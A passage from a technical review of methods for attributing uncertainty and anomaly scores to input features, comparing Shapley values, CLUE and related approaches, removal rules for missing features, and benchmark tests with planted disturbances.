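CLUE's advantage comes mostly from cases where the model was certain. The advantage is good evidence that CLUE helps with this task, but no group received SHAP explanations. In a separate comparison on images of digits, Antorán and colleagues ran SHAP on the scores for individual classes. They objected that SHAP requires the user to choose a class, which is awkward when several are plausible. The objection doesn't apply when the payoff is entropy, because entropy is a single number that covers all the classes.

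The researchers used artificial data with a known source of noise to measure how well each method reduced uncertainty without moving far from the original input. CLUE did best in four of ten comparisons, including both comparisons on images. Another method, which replaces selected features with their expected values, also did best in four.

CLUE depends heavily on its generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one, just reconstructing an uncertain digit removed much of the uncertainty, because the reconstruction smoothed away the unusual strokes. CLUE then highlighted features that the generative model couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had made the classifier uncertain.

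CLUE requires an uncertainty measure with usable gradients, which rules out tree ensembles. Shapley values have no such restriction. Watson and colleagues overstate CLUE's limits when they object that it works only for Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over their weights. Antorán and colleagues also used it to explain noise in ordinary networks.

The defendant's two alternatives also show that CLUE doesn't have a unique answer. *δ-CLUE* (2021) makes use of this by offering a varied set of changes that stay close to the original. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) points out that having several suggestions is useful because people can't act on some of them, such as changing their age. It also finds changes that move whole groups of uncertain cases towards certainty, which takes less computation than searching for each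 case.

### General objections to Shapley values

Other critics reject Shapley values as explanations of any model. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. They show that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

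For example, suppose an alarm sounds if either of two independent sensors is high, and each is high half the time. The first is currently high and the second is low. The first reading alone guarantees the alarm, so the second is irrelevant. The probability of an alarm is 3/4 with neither reading known, 1 with only the first known, 1/2 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are therefore 3/8 for the first sensor and −1/8 for the second.

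The −1/8 is defensible, because a low second reading makes an alarm less likely when the first reading is unknown. But an operator who wants to know why the alarm sounded needs only the first sensor's reading. The objection therefore applies to alarms and to agents that choose among a few actions. It has less force for a continuous score such as a variance, because guaranteeing the score's exact value usually requires every feature that affects it, so nearly all of those features are relevant.

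*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values mislead because they include coalitions that shouldn't count. In the alarm example, the second sensor's share comes entirely from the coalition in which the first is missing. Two results on anomalies also support using fewer coalitions. Orchard and colleagues argue for adding causes before effects, and Blum and colleagues prove that one term can replace the whole sum when sensors are independent.

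Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that the cooperative game behind Shapley values doesn't suit the purposes people use it for. They advise against Shapley values except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

The redesigned games partly address this objection, because payoffs such as local entropy and the return in SVERL's outcome game have a clear meaning on their own. The average over all coalitions is harder to interpret, because a doctor or engineer usually faces one set of known features.

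Shapley values have another limit when a forecast has several outputs. Koenen and colleagues cite a proof by Biccari and colleagues that any attribution method satisfying Shapley's axioms for a list of outputs must treat each output separately. Such a method will miss a feature that affects only the dependence between outputs, unless the analyst uses it to divide a single number, such as the joint entropy, among the features.

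### How to compare uncertainty attributions

Researchers have tested these alternatives in ways that are hard to compare. Bley and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty fell as they removed features, while Antorán and colleagues measured how well people could predict the model's uncertainty. An explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Schiller (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, adapts Co-12, an established framework for evaluating explanations, to explanations of uncertainty. She applies eight metrics to combinations of uncertainty measures and attribution methods, on tabular and image data. She also introduces a property called conveyance, which requires feature attributions to reliably reflect a deliberate increase in epistemic uncertainty.

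Gradient-based methods did better on conveyance and consistency than methods that alter the inputs. KernelSHAP also alters inputs, which is a reason for caution in using it. Estimating uncertainty by switching off random connections in a network gave better results on most metrics than Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off whole units. An explanation may therefore do badly because of the uncertainty estimate it starts from, even if the attribution method is sound.

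Most metrics ranked the methods consistently from case to case, but the methods agreed little with one another. Two analysts using different methods could therefore give different reasons for the same model's uncertainty. Schiller concludes that no single metric is enough to judge which explanation is better.

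## What should replace a missing feature

Two explanations of the same score may differ only because they fill in missing features in different ways. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend unconditional sampling for almost every use. Aas, Jullum and Løland oppose it in risk management because it runs the model on combinations of values that never occur and can exaggerate the attributions of highly correlated features. Both sides developed their arguments for predictions, and some of those arguments change when the payoff is an uncertainty measure, an anomaly score or an agent's action.

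### The arguments about predictions

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature of the world from a model's input. Tall patients tend to weigh more, but typing a larger number into a model's height field doesn't change the number in its weight field. Setting one input by hand therefore leaves the joint distribution of the other inputs unchanged, and averaging over that distribution is unconditional sampling. The argument doesn't require knowing how height affects weight, because its only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

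They tested the two rules on linear functions, taking the correct attribution of a feature to be its coefficient times its deviation from the mean. For a linear function, unconditional sampling gives this product, apart from sampling error, so it was almost certain to do better. It did better on both simulated data and measurements of smartphone users' movements.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend a fixed baseline because it lets the analyst choose the comparison. If a bank rejects a loan application, the baseline can share the applicant's age, so that the explanation credits only things the applicant could change. They also prove that the baseline method is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms about the model rather than the game. When no baseline stands out, they suggest averaging over random ones, which amounts to unconditional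 sampling.

They object to conditional sampling mainly because it credits features the model doesn't use. In their linear model of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, yet conditional sampling gave them non-zero attributions.

They also say that conditional sampling violates linearity, which would be a serious problem for anyone splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. However, their example treats each of two functions as a one-player game and the sum of the functions as a two-player game. When both features are players in all three games, the second feature gets 11.25 and 2 for the two functions and 13.25 for their sum, so linearity holds.

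Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) make the fullest case for conditional sampling in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They argue that two models that behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. To show that unconditional sampling can break this rule, they trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to suppress its direct dependence on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of the data, presumably because other features reveal a person's sex. Unconditional sampling gave sex an attribution of zero in the fine-tuned network, while conditional sampling gave similar explanations for both networks. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know that the fine-tuning had barely changed the predictions.

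In another experiment, Frye and colleagues used ten features to predict LSD use and trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those features. The gain in accuracy from adding each feature agreed with the conditional attributions for a single forest that used all ten. TreeSHAP's attributions for that forest roughly followed the unconditional ones, so its approximate conditional version may not give conditional values.

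These results suggest that unconditional sampling shows which inputs the software uses, while conditional sampling shows what the features reveal about the output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* draws the same distinction and describes the extrapolation in unconditional sampling as a drawback when the goal is to learn what the features reveal.

*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise by Taufiq and colleagues. Their method sets the known features as in unconditional sampling but discards completed records that fall outside a region around the data. It uses a second model to identify those records, and the explanation may depend on how good that model is.

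### Scores that are high away from the data

Unconditional sampling can create impossible inputs when it fills in missing features. An anomaly detector should give these inputs high scores, because it is designed to detect unusual combinations, so the sampling adds new anomalies to the explanation of the original one. This problem differs from the usual objection to impossible inputs, which is that a model's output for them is arbitrary.

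Frye and colleagues showed this with 10,000 artificial records of 20 readings each. In a normal record, all 20 readings are close to 0 or all are close to 1. In an outlier, the first five readings are close to one of these values and the other 15 are close to the other. An isolation forest detected the outliers perfectly. The researchers counted an explanation as correct only if the first five readings had the five largest attributions.

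Unconditional sampling was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when the readings had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional sampling had a much lower error rate. Suppose the known features are three readings close to 1. Half the time, unconditional sampling replaces the other readings with ones from a record whose readings are close to 0, and the mixture looks like an outlier even though the three known readings are normal.

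But Frye and colleagues drew the conditional samples from the distributions that had generated the data, including the outliers, so their conditional rule used information about the pattern it was supposed to find. Most engineers have only normal data, so they face the problem that Takeishi and Kawahara raised, which is that conditional distributions are hard to estimate for anomalies.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe an extreme version of this problem. Suppose an analyst estimates conditional averages from matching records, and every value in the case being explained is unique. Once any feature is known, the only matching record is the case itself. The first feature added therefore moves the payoff from the average to the full score, and later features add nothing. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does.

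Sensor readings with many decimal places rarely repeat, and anomalous ones are the least likely to. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions when they changed the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and they were unsure how large it should be.

Epistemic uncertainty also tends to be high away from the data, because the data don't constrain the members of an ensemble to agree there. Suppose two binary features, x1 and x2, are always equal, with each value occurring half the time, and an ensemble has two members, one predicting x1 and the other x1·x2. The members agree on every real case, so the variance between them is zero on all of them. At the input (1, 1), conditional sampling gives both features an attribution of zero. Unconditional sampling also evaluates the ensemble at (1, 0), where the members disagree, and gives x1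 an attribution of 1/16 and x2 one of −1/16. These attributions describe how the ensemble would behave if the features ever differed, so they don't help someone who wants to know why one real case is more uncertain than another.

### One reading under four rules

A small example shows how much the rule matters. Two sensors each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. They read 0 and 3. The payoff is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The fourth rule in the table is Takeishi and Kawahara's search for the lowest score, without the penalty for moving away from the actual reading:

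| | Mean replacement | Unconditional sampling | Conditional sampling | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sensor known | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only sensor 1 known | 0 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only sensor 2 known | 12.5 | 13.89 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Both known | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Attribution to sensor 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Attribution to sensor 2 | 12.5 | 12 | 8 | 8.5 |

Most of the differences come from the third row. When only sensor 2 is known, mean replacement sets sensor 1 to 0, which is its actual reading, so learning it doesn't change the score. Unconditional sampling draws values around 0, most of which are unlikely given sensor 2's reading of 3. Conditional sampling draws values around 2.4, the value the correlation predicts, and the search for the lowest score picks exactly 2.4. Under these last two rules, learning that sensor 1 actually reads 0 raises the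 score because 0 is far from 2.4.

Apart from a constant, the four rules give only two answers, depending on whether the replacement for a missing reading takes the known reading into account. Conditional sampling and the lowest score differ by 0.5 for each sensor, and so do unconditional sampling and mean replacement. For this payoff and normally distributed data, these differences are the same whatever the sensors read.

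Some software draws each missing feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the missing features. Janzing and colleagues' argument doesn't support this, because setting one input leaves the relationships among the others intact. In the example, the average payoff with neither sensor known would rise from 1 to 2.78, and the attributions would be −1.39 and 11.11. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that drawing features separately makes the problem of impossible inputs worse, but that analysts rated this version the clearest in its study.

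The penalty in Takeishi and Kawahara's original search also affects the result, because it allows almost no change in a reading that is near 0. The search then attributes almost none of the 12.5 to sensor 1 and almost all of it to sensor 2, as mean replacement does.

If replacement values must come from a region around the data, there may be none to sample. For example, if sensor 2 read 3.1, no value of sensor 1 would bring the pair inside the ellipse that contains 99 per cent of normal readings.

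Mayrhofer and Filzmoser chose mean replacement partly because conditional expectations require assumptions about the distribution and may need a separate calculation for every coalition. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the resulting formula, a Shapley decomposition of the Mahalanobis distance, to measurements that form curves, to show which variable was unusual and during which interval.

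None of the rules can determine which sensor is faulty. Perhaps both sensors should read 0 and the second has risen to 3, or perhaps they should read 2.4 and 3 and the first has fallen to 0. The reading is the same in both cases, so each rule gives the same attributions. All four rank sensor 2 first, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second.

An engineer can do better by making an assumption about how sensors fail. Suppose the two sensors fail equally often, and a failed sensor is equally likely to show any value. A healthy sensor is about 90 times as likely to read close to 0 as close to 3, so the odds are 90 to 1 that sensor 2 is faulty. If sensor 1 is an old model that fails 200 times as often, the odds favour sensor 1 instead. No removal rule can supply this information about failures, because it isn't in the score or the normal data. Using noise terms as players avoids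 the choice between conditional and unconditional sampling, but it requires a causal model.

### A yes-or-no test for each sensor

An engineer who needs to know whether each sensor is under attack can use either of the two tests that Blum and colleagues compare. One flags a sensor if its Shapley value exceeds a threshold, and the other, which uses a single term of the Shapley formula, flags it if the sensor's own score does. They choose each threshold to minimise that test's probability of error. The payoff is:

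v(S) = −ln p(x_S)

Here p(x_S) is the probability density of the known readings under normal conditions. The calculation doesn't use the missing sensors' readings, so nothing has to replace them.

Conditional sampling, which averages −ln p(x) over the missing readings given the known ones, gives this payoff, v(S), plus the entropy of the missing readings. For normally distributed data, that entropy does not depend on the known readings. The payoff v(S) also equals the lowest-score payoff plus constants. At the reading (0, 3), each attribution is 0.66 higher than under the lowest-score payoff, which does not affect the test because the threshold can rise by the same amount.

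If the sensors are independent, the joint density is the product of the separate densities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Sensor i then adds −ln p(x_i) to every coalition it joins. The weights in the Shapley formula add up to 1, so the sensor's Shapley value equals its own score, and the two tests are identical. A second theorem extends the result to any payoff that is a sum of single-feature payoffs.

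Blum and colleagues checked the first theorem with 20 million simulated readings, half of them with an attack on sensor 1. They tried 12 combinations of noise and attack, with the attacker adding a constant, a normally distributed amount or a uniformly distributed amount. The two tests had the same error rate in all 12. For example, both were wrong 0.87 per cent of the time when the attacker added 10 to a sensor with a standard deviation of 2.

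They then gave the two sensors a correlation of 0.8 and attacked only sensor 2, adding between 1 and 20 to its reading. (The text gives 2 as the standard deviation, but the graph's caption gives it as the variance.) As the attack grew, the probability that the Shapley test also flagged sensor 1 approached 1. The single-sensor test's false-alarm rate stayed constant, because an attack on sensor 2 doesn't change sensor 1's reading.

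The reason is visible in the formula. With both sensors standardised, sensor 1's Shapley value is, apart from constants:

φ_1 = ¼ [ x1² − x2² + (x1² − 1.6·x1·x2 + x2²) / 0.36 ]

The terms in x2² add up to 0.44·x2², so a large enough attack on sensor 2 pushes sensor 1 over any fixed threshold. An x2² term remains whenever the correlation is not zero.

The same problem occurs with any number of jointly normal sensors. A healthy sensor that is correlated with the attacked one narrows the range in which the attacked sensor's reading should lie. This makes a large attack look even less likely, so the healthy sensor's Shapley value rises.

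The removal rule affects how bad the problem gets. With mean replacement, sensor 1's attribution is x1·(x1 − 0.8·x2)/0.72. A large positive attack on sensor 2 makes this attribution strongly positive if sensor 1 reads below its mean and strongly negative if it reads above. The false-alarm rate would therefore approach one half instead of one.

Blum and colleagues' simulation is stronger evidence against applying a fixed threshold to Shapley values than against ranking sensors by them. In a large attack on sensor 2, that sensor's Shapley value contains the term 0.94·x2², about twice the corresponding term in sensor 1's value, so sensor 2 still ranks first, as it does with mean replacement.

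The single-sensor test also has a weakness that the simulation wasn't designed to show. If sensor 1 falls from 2.4 to 0, it gives its most ordinary reading, so a test of sensor 1 alone won't flag it. Only the relationship between the sensors shows that something is wrong. Takeishi and Kawahara likewise found that scores for single features worked well in some of their tests and failed in others.

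### Agents and impossible states

For agents, Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional sampling, which avoids impossible states but may credit a feature that the policy never reads. They consider this a minor problem because, outside contrived examples, a neural network usually makes some use of every feature. But conditional sampling can still give half the credit to a feature that the network barely uses.

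Their vehicle that follows road signs makes the comparison concrete. On its route, the sign at the first junction shows right and 10 miles, and the sign at the second shows left and 2 miles. Three programs could drive this route identically. The attributions for turning right at the first junction would be:

| Program | Unconditional sampling: direction, distance | Conditional sampling: direction, distance |
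| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the direction | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Uses only the distance | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Turns right only for "right" with 10 miles, otherwise left | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The programs get different attributions under unconditional sampling but not under conditional sampling. The difference comes only from their responses to two signs that don't exist on the route: right with 2 miles, and left with 10 miles. If the policy is a neural network that was never trained on such signs, its responses to them may be arbitrary by-products of training, and the attributions may therefore be arbitrary too.

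The program could still encounter these signs if a painter made a mistake or a camera misread a number. An engineer who wants to know what the vehicle would do in those cases needs the program's actual response, even if it is accidental, and conditional sampling would hide it. Conditional sampling is better for finding out what information the vehicle's normal driving reflects.

The choice also depends on which of the three games the analyst is using. In the behaviour and outcome games, the analyst can leave the vehicle at the real junction, show it a false sign, and observe what it does and what return it collects. In the prediction game, an estimate of the return from the state the sign describes can't be right or wrong, because no junction on the route has the destination to the right and 2 miles away.

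## Whether the attributions find a disturbance that was planted

The removal rules divide the same anomaly score differently, and we can't tell from theory alone which division would help a repair crew. Researchers therefore disturb a feature themselves, or make it control the noise in an outcome, and then check whether the attributions identify that feature.

An attribution method passes only if the model responds to the disturbance and the explanation describes that response. If a network never learned that age makes an outcome noisier, an accurate explanation of the network attributes nothing to age and fails the test. Schiller points out that such tests rely on prior knowledge about the data rather than the model's internals, so they don't measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. They are more useful to an engineer looking for a fault than to an auditor who wants to know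 what the software does.

The same success rate is also far more impressive with 100 features than with two. Schiller describes a test by Brown and Talbert with only two features, which measured how often a feature outside its normal range had the larger attribution. If only one feature is out of range, guessing picks it half the time with two features, but only 1% of the time with 100.

### Features that control the noise

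Watson and colleagues adapted a standard benchmark by Friedman, in which ten features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The first five determine a quantity Y:

Y = 10 sin(π·X1·X2) + 20 (X3 − 0.5)² + 10·X4 + 5·X5 + noise

A second quantity, Z, follows the same formula with X6 to X10 in place of X1 to X5. Its noise has a standard deviation equal to Y rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first five features therefore control how noisy Z is, and the other five control its mean.

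The researchers trained boosted trees on 2,000 cases to predict Z, then trained a second model to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. They ran TreeSHAP on both. The attributions clustered around zero for the first five features when explaining the mean and for the other five when explaining the variance, as they should.

They then deleted some of the data at random, this time with 5,000 training cases. When half the cells were missing, ranking the features by the size of their attributions gave an AUC of 0.682. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen noise driver ranks above a randomly chosen other feature, so random guessing would give 0.5. Here, an AUC of 0.682 means that about 17 of the 25 such pairs are in the right order. This is better than chance, but someone using the ranking to decide which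 missing values to pay for would often choose the wrong ones. X5 is also easier to miss than X4 because it contributes only a quarter as much variance to Y.

In another experiment, Watson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of four public datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, radar signals and sonar. They added slight noise to one randomly chosen feature of the test records and compared the attributions of entropy before and after. The disturbed feature received large attributions, some positive and some negative, although its values rarely left the range of the training data. Watson and colleagues show this in plots and don't report how often the disturbed feature ranked first. The comparison also requires undisturbed records. An analyst could compare this month's records with last month's, but someone explaining a single uncertain case has no earlier version of it.

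Watson and colleagues also used the Friedman data to check the intervals described earlier, which contained about as many new attributions as intended. This is weaker evidence, because the guarantee requires only that the new cases come from the same population. The guarantee would also hold for a method that always attributed the noise to X6.

### Which model learned the noise

Iversen and colleagues applied KernelSHAP to a network's variance output and compared this approach with Watson and colleagues' method and with CLUE, which searches for a similar input with less uncertainty. They used the artificial and real data described earlier, each with five planted noise features. In the simple setting for the real datasets, the standard deviation of the noise was the absolute sum of the five features. The complex setting also included their squares and products, and they copied each real training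 record 50 times before adding the noise, to give the models more to learn from.

The table shows the average percentage of the five noise features that each method placed in its top five for a single case. The last row gives the result of ranking features at random, counting each of the four original LSAT features once:

| | Red wines | Ailerons | LSAT | Artificial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
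| KernelSHAP on the variance output, simple noise | 85 | 88 | 93 | 85 |
| Watson and colleagues' method, simple noise | 41 | 52 | 79 | 59 |
| CLUE, simple noise | 38 | 41 | 54 | 7 |
| KernelSHAP on the variance output, complex noise | 90 | 88 | 92 | 70 |
| Watson and colleagues' method, complex noise | 72 | 88 | 92 | 49 |
| CLUE, complex noise | 65 | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| Random ranking | 31 | 11 | 56 | 7 |

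The first two methods both use Shapley values to divide an uncertainty estimate, so comparing them is not really a test of attribution. Iversen and colleagues applied their own method to a neural network and Watson and colleagues' method to boosted trees, which had to learn the noise from another model's errors. With 50 copies of the training data, the trees matched the neural network on two of the three real datasets, even though the noise was more complicated. The earlier gap was therefore probably due mostly to how well each model had learned the noise.

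Overall, CLUE does no better than chance on the artificial data, but it does much better on the most uncertain cases. Iversen and colleagues averaged the attributions over groups of 200 cases and checked the top five features again. CLUE found 85 per cent of the noise features for the most uncertain cases, 5 per cent for random cases and 2 per cent for the least uncertain ones. CLUE looks for ways to lower the uncertainty, and there are few when it is already low. KernelSHAP found all five features in every group, so it can also explain why a model is unusually certain.

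All the noise features in these tests were separate from the features that determined the mean. Iversen and colleagues separated them to make the correct answer unambiguous, and they acknowledge that real features often affect both the mean and the noise. A patient's age, for instance, could change both the expected outcome and its spread.

The results also differed between tables and images, and SHAP led only on tables. The image test used 500,000 synthetic pictures, each with a white digit and a grey digit. The white digit sets the mean of the outcome and the grey digit its standard deviation, so a white 7 with a grey 2 gives a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 2. An explanation of the variance should therefore highlight the grey digit. Layer-wise relevance propagation gave the grey digit 94 per cent of the attribution, SHAP gave it 54 per cent, and integrated gradients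 gave more to the white digit than to the grey one.

### A misleading negative score

Schiller tested attributions on wine data by moving each of 11 features in turn to four standard deviations above its mean. The score is the feature's improvement in rank divided by its old rank, so a feature that rises from eighth to second scores 0.75. Three methods that use the network's gradients or internal structure scored about 0.7. SHAP scored −0.5 and LIME −2.0. Schiller interprets these negative scores as the shifted features moving down the ranking.

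However, the scale is lopsided, because a rise can never score more than 1 but a fall from first place to eleventh scores −10. A method that always ranked the shifted feature first would average 0.73, and random ranking would average −0.65. The three successful methods were therefore almost perfect, while SHAP did about as well as random ranking.

This doesn't contradict Iversen and colleagues' results, because Schiller used SHAP differently. She followed Bley and colleagues' scheme, in which a feature's contribution is the variance of its attributions across many predictions. Her version of SHAP estimates each attribution from random samples, so sampling error adds to that variance. When she repeated the calculation for the same input, the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.01. Schiller expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because random sampling violates the scheme's assumptions. She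 included them to test whether her metrics would detect this.

The test may also have been too easy for the successful methods. One of them multiplies each input by the slope of the prediction. If the inputs are standardised, a feature shifted to 4 gets 16 times the variance it would get at 1, even if the network's slopes vary no more than before. A feature with a large shift can therefore rank first simply because its value is large.

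On images of digits, Schiller inverted the colours of 25 patches, and all four methods she tested had negative scores. She suggests that the way she disturbed the images may explain this. Scores on this test also varied so much from image to image that the methods could hardly be ranked.

When a model has several outputs, a test with a planted effect can also check at which steps of a forecast a feature acts. In Koenen and colleagues' artificial forecast, one feature's effect on the variance grew with each step, and so did its attributions.

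### Altered readings in six datasets

Takeishi and Kawahara tested explanations of anomaly scores on six datasets with between 6 and 274 features. They used four scores. The first was the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian mixture, which describes non-anomalous data as several overlapping normal distributions. Two more came from a variational autoencoder, including its reconstruction error. The fourth came from a network that combines an autoencoder with a Gaussian mixture.

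Each trial took a normal record and moved one randomly chosen feature up or down by between one and two standard deviations. In Lympho, where all features are yes-or-no, the trial flipped the value instead. Each method's score on a dataset is its mean reciprocal rank over 100 trials. A trial scores 1 if the altered feature has the highest attribution, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes tenth. This rewards first place heavily, so a method that puts the feature first half the time and hundredth the rest of the time scores about the same as one that always puts it second.

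The table gives the results for the Gaussian mixture. "Lowest score" is Takeishi and Kawahara's own search-based game. The column for random rankings follows from the number of features:

| Dataset (features) | Random ranking | Per-feature scores | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP with nearest cases | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thyroid (6) | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| BreastW (9) | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
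| U2R (10) | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lympho (59) | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Musk (166) | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Arrhythmia (274) | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The redesigned game beat KernelSHAP on five of the six datasets. On Thyroid, KernelSHAP scored 0.51, which is not much better than guessing. The game's win on Musk is more impressive, because its score of 0.95 means that it almost always identified the altered feature out of 166.

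Much of this advantage may come from the choice of replacement values rather than the new payoff. The ordinary KernelSHAP in the table fills in missing features from the same eight cluster centres for every record. The version in the next column uses the eight training cases most similar to the record. Over the five numerical datasets and all four scores, the average reciprocal rank is 0.42 for ordinary KernelSHAP, 0.70 with the nearest cases and 0.69 for the redesigned game. An engineer with numerical data could therefore get most of the benefit from standard software by changing the background data. The redesigned game, however, doesn't need stored training data and still works on Lympho, where the nearest cases gave results close to chance for every score.

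On U2R, a network-intrusion dataset, the simple per-feature scores reached 0.87 with the mixture, while the redesigned game reached only 0.56. The redesigned game reached 0.87 and 0.90 on the same data with the two autoencoder scores, so its failure seems specific to the mixture. On the largest dataset, no method did better than 0.19 with the combined network. Takeishi and Kawahara think this network's score may be hard to divide among the features because it isn't additive.

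They also altered three features at a time and measured the AUC. The ranking of the methods was similar, but the differences were smaller. On Musk with the Gaussian mixture, the redesigned game scored 0.95 and KernelSHAP 0.76.

### Independent noise and correlated features

Takeishi and Kawahara suggest that the per-feature scores did well because the noise they added was independent of the original data. Such noise changes one reading without affecting the others. Real faults often affect several readings at once. A worn bearing, for example, may raise a machine's temperature, vibration and power use. A separate score for each reading would then flag all three without showing where the fault began. Budhathoki and colleagues simulated this situation more closely by disturbing a variable's noise term and letting the effects spread through a causal graph.

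Blum and colleagues proved that if the features are independent, a log-likelihood score is a sum of per-feature scores, and a Shapley calculation adds nothing. If the features are correlated, a disturbance can make a reading look more ordinary, as when the sensor in the earlier example fell from 2.4 to 0, and a separate score for that reading then misses the disturbance. This may be why per-feature scores were almost useless with the mixture model on the Musk dataset.

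Per-feature scores can still work with correlated data if they come from a model that uses the correlations. An autoencoder reconstructs each reading partly from the others, so its error for one feature reflects their relationship. On Musk, these errors scored 0.98, slightly above the redesigned game's 0.97. Over all six datasets, both methods averaged 0.72. So someone with a variational autoencoder could start with its errors, at least when looking for a single altered reading. Someone with a Gaussian mixture has good reason to use the redesigned game.

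The uncertainty tests with planted noise mostly avoid this problem, because the features that drove the noise were independent of the other features in both the Friedman data and Iversen and colleagues' tables.

Watson and colleagues examined correlation in a separate experiment with four normally distributed features, where a formula gives the correct attributions of entropy. They compared KernelSHAP with several methods that sample missing features based on the known ones. No method was best throughout, and most approached the correct values as the data grew. When correlations were stronger, the methods that accounted for them tended to have smaller errors.

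This result is partly a matter of definition. Watson and colleagues' payoff uses conditional sampling. KernelSHAP doesn't, so it estimates a different quantity. Janzing and colleagues' test on linear functions favoured unconditional sampling for the opposite reason. Such experiments show how accurately software calculates a chosen attribution, but not which attribution an engineer should choose. Tests with altered readings are more useful for making that choice, because the researcher knows which reading changed without first choosing a game.

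### Anomalies that nobody planted

Takeishi and Kawahara also tried real anomalies, for which they had no list of causes. As a substitute, they used the feature that differed most between all the anomalous test records and the normal ones. They then checked how highly each method ranked that feature for individual anomalies.

The agreement was weaker and less consistent. With the Gaussian mixture, the redesigned game scored 0.97 on Thyroid but only 0.28 on BreastW, slightly below the score of a random ranking. Integrated gradients beat the redesigned game on U2R, by 0.90 to 0.75, and KernelSHAP beat it on Lympho, by 0.37 to 0.23.

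A low score here may not mean the explanation is wrong. Suppose 60 intruders each make too many login attempts and 40 others open too many files. Login attempts may differ most between intruders and normal users, but a good explanation for the 40 would rank file access first. Takeishi and Kawahara accept that their substitute is imperfect and conclude only that the results suggest Shapley values are useful.

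Experts can provide better answers by labelling individual cases. *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection* (Tritscher, Krause and Hotho, 2023) uses two datasets of this kind. The first comes from a business game played in real accounting software, in which some participants committed fraud. It has 32,337 records of normal business for training and 86 fraudulent records, in which auditing experts marked the entries that indicate each type of fraud. The second has photographs of wire mesh, 264 without defects for training and 57 with defects for testing, and people marked the defective pixels by hand.

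These labels describe what an expert would look for, which may differ from what the detector used. Suppose auditors mark four suspicious entries in a record, but the detector raises the alarm because of only one. An explanation that attributes the alarm entirely to that entry is correct about the detector, yet its cosine similarity to the auditors' labels is 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Tritscher and colleagues argue that a detector can succeed by relying heavily on a few telling features, so they also report the AUC, which puts more weight on whether the top-ranked features are relevant.

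They also chose detectors that work well on these datasets, since an explanation may disagree with the experts because the detector is wrong. For the accounting data, they passed over the most accurate detector because an earlier study had found its decisions erratic. Choosing detectors this way makes the comparison between explanation methods fairer, but it probably makes the results look better than they would for an ordinary detector in use. An auditor who depends on both the detector and the explanation needs to know how often the two together identify the right entry.

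### Agents without an answer key

None of the studies of reinforcement learning agents described above disturbs chosen features and scores the attributions on whether they identify those features. A researcher can decide what makes an artificial outcome noisy, or alter a sensor reading, but training determines how an agent uses its features. Disturbing an observation doesn't reveal the correct attribution either. In Beechey and colleagues' grid where the best move is always north, a false y-coordinate needn't change the agent's action, and it would then be correct to attribute none of that action to the y-coordinate. If the action does change, the agent goes on to reach different states, so a lower return may also depend on features the researcher didn't alter.

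The rules of a game can sometimes show which features matter, as in Minesweeper, where only one square revealed the position of a mine. Heuillet and colleagues came closest to planting a known answer when they gave three predators different speeds and found that the attributions ranked them correctly. But their experiment attributed credit to whole agents, so it doesn't show whether a method can find the important features of one agent's observations.

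A researcher could also write the policy by hand, for example by programming a vehicle to follow only the direction on a road sign, and then check the attributions. The researcher would need to choose a removal rule first, because the correct attribution for the distance depends on it, as the earlier comparison of three such programs showed.

Adding a random number to the agent's observations before training would avoid that choice. The number would be independent of everything else, so under either rule it should get credit for the agent's actions only if the agent had learned to respond to it. If it did get credit, the researcher could change only the number and see whether the agent acted differently.

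## Whether the explanations can be computed at scale and help people

An attribution method that passes a planted test may still be too slow to use, or may make no difference to the person who reads the result. Researchers have studied speed much more carefully than usefulness.

### Why exact values are expensive

A model with 36 features has about 69 billion coalitions, so a computer that evaluated a million per second would need 19 hours to explain one case. Some scores don't require evaluating every coalition. For example, there is a closed formula for the Shapley values of the squared Mahalanobis distance.

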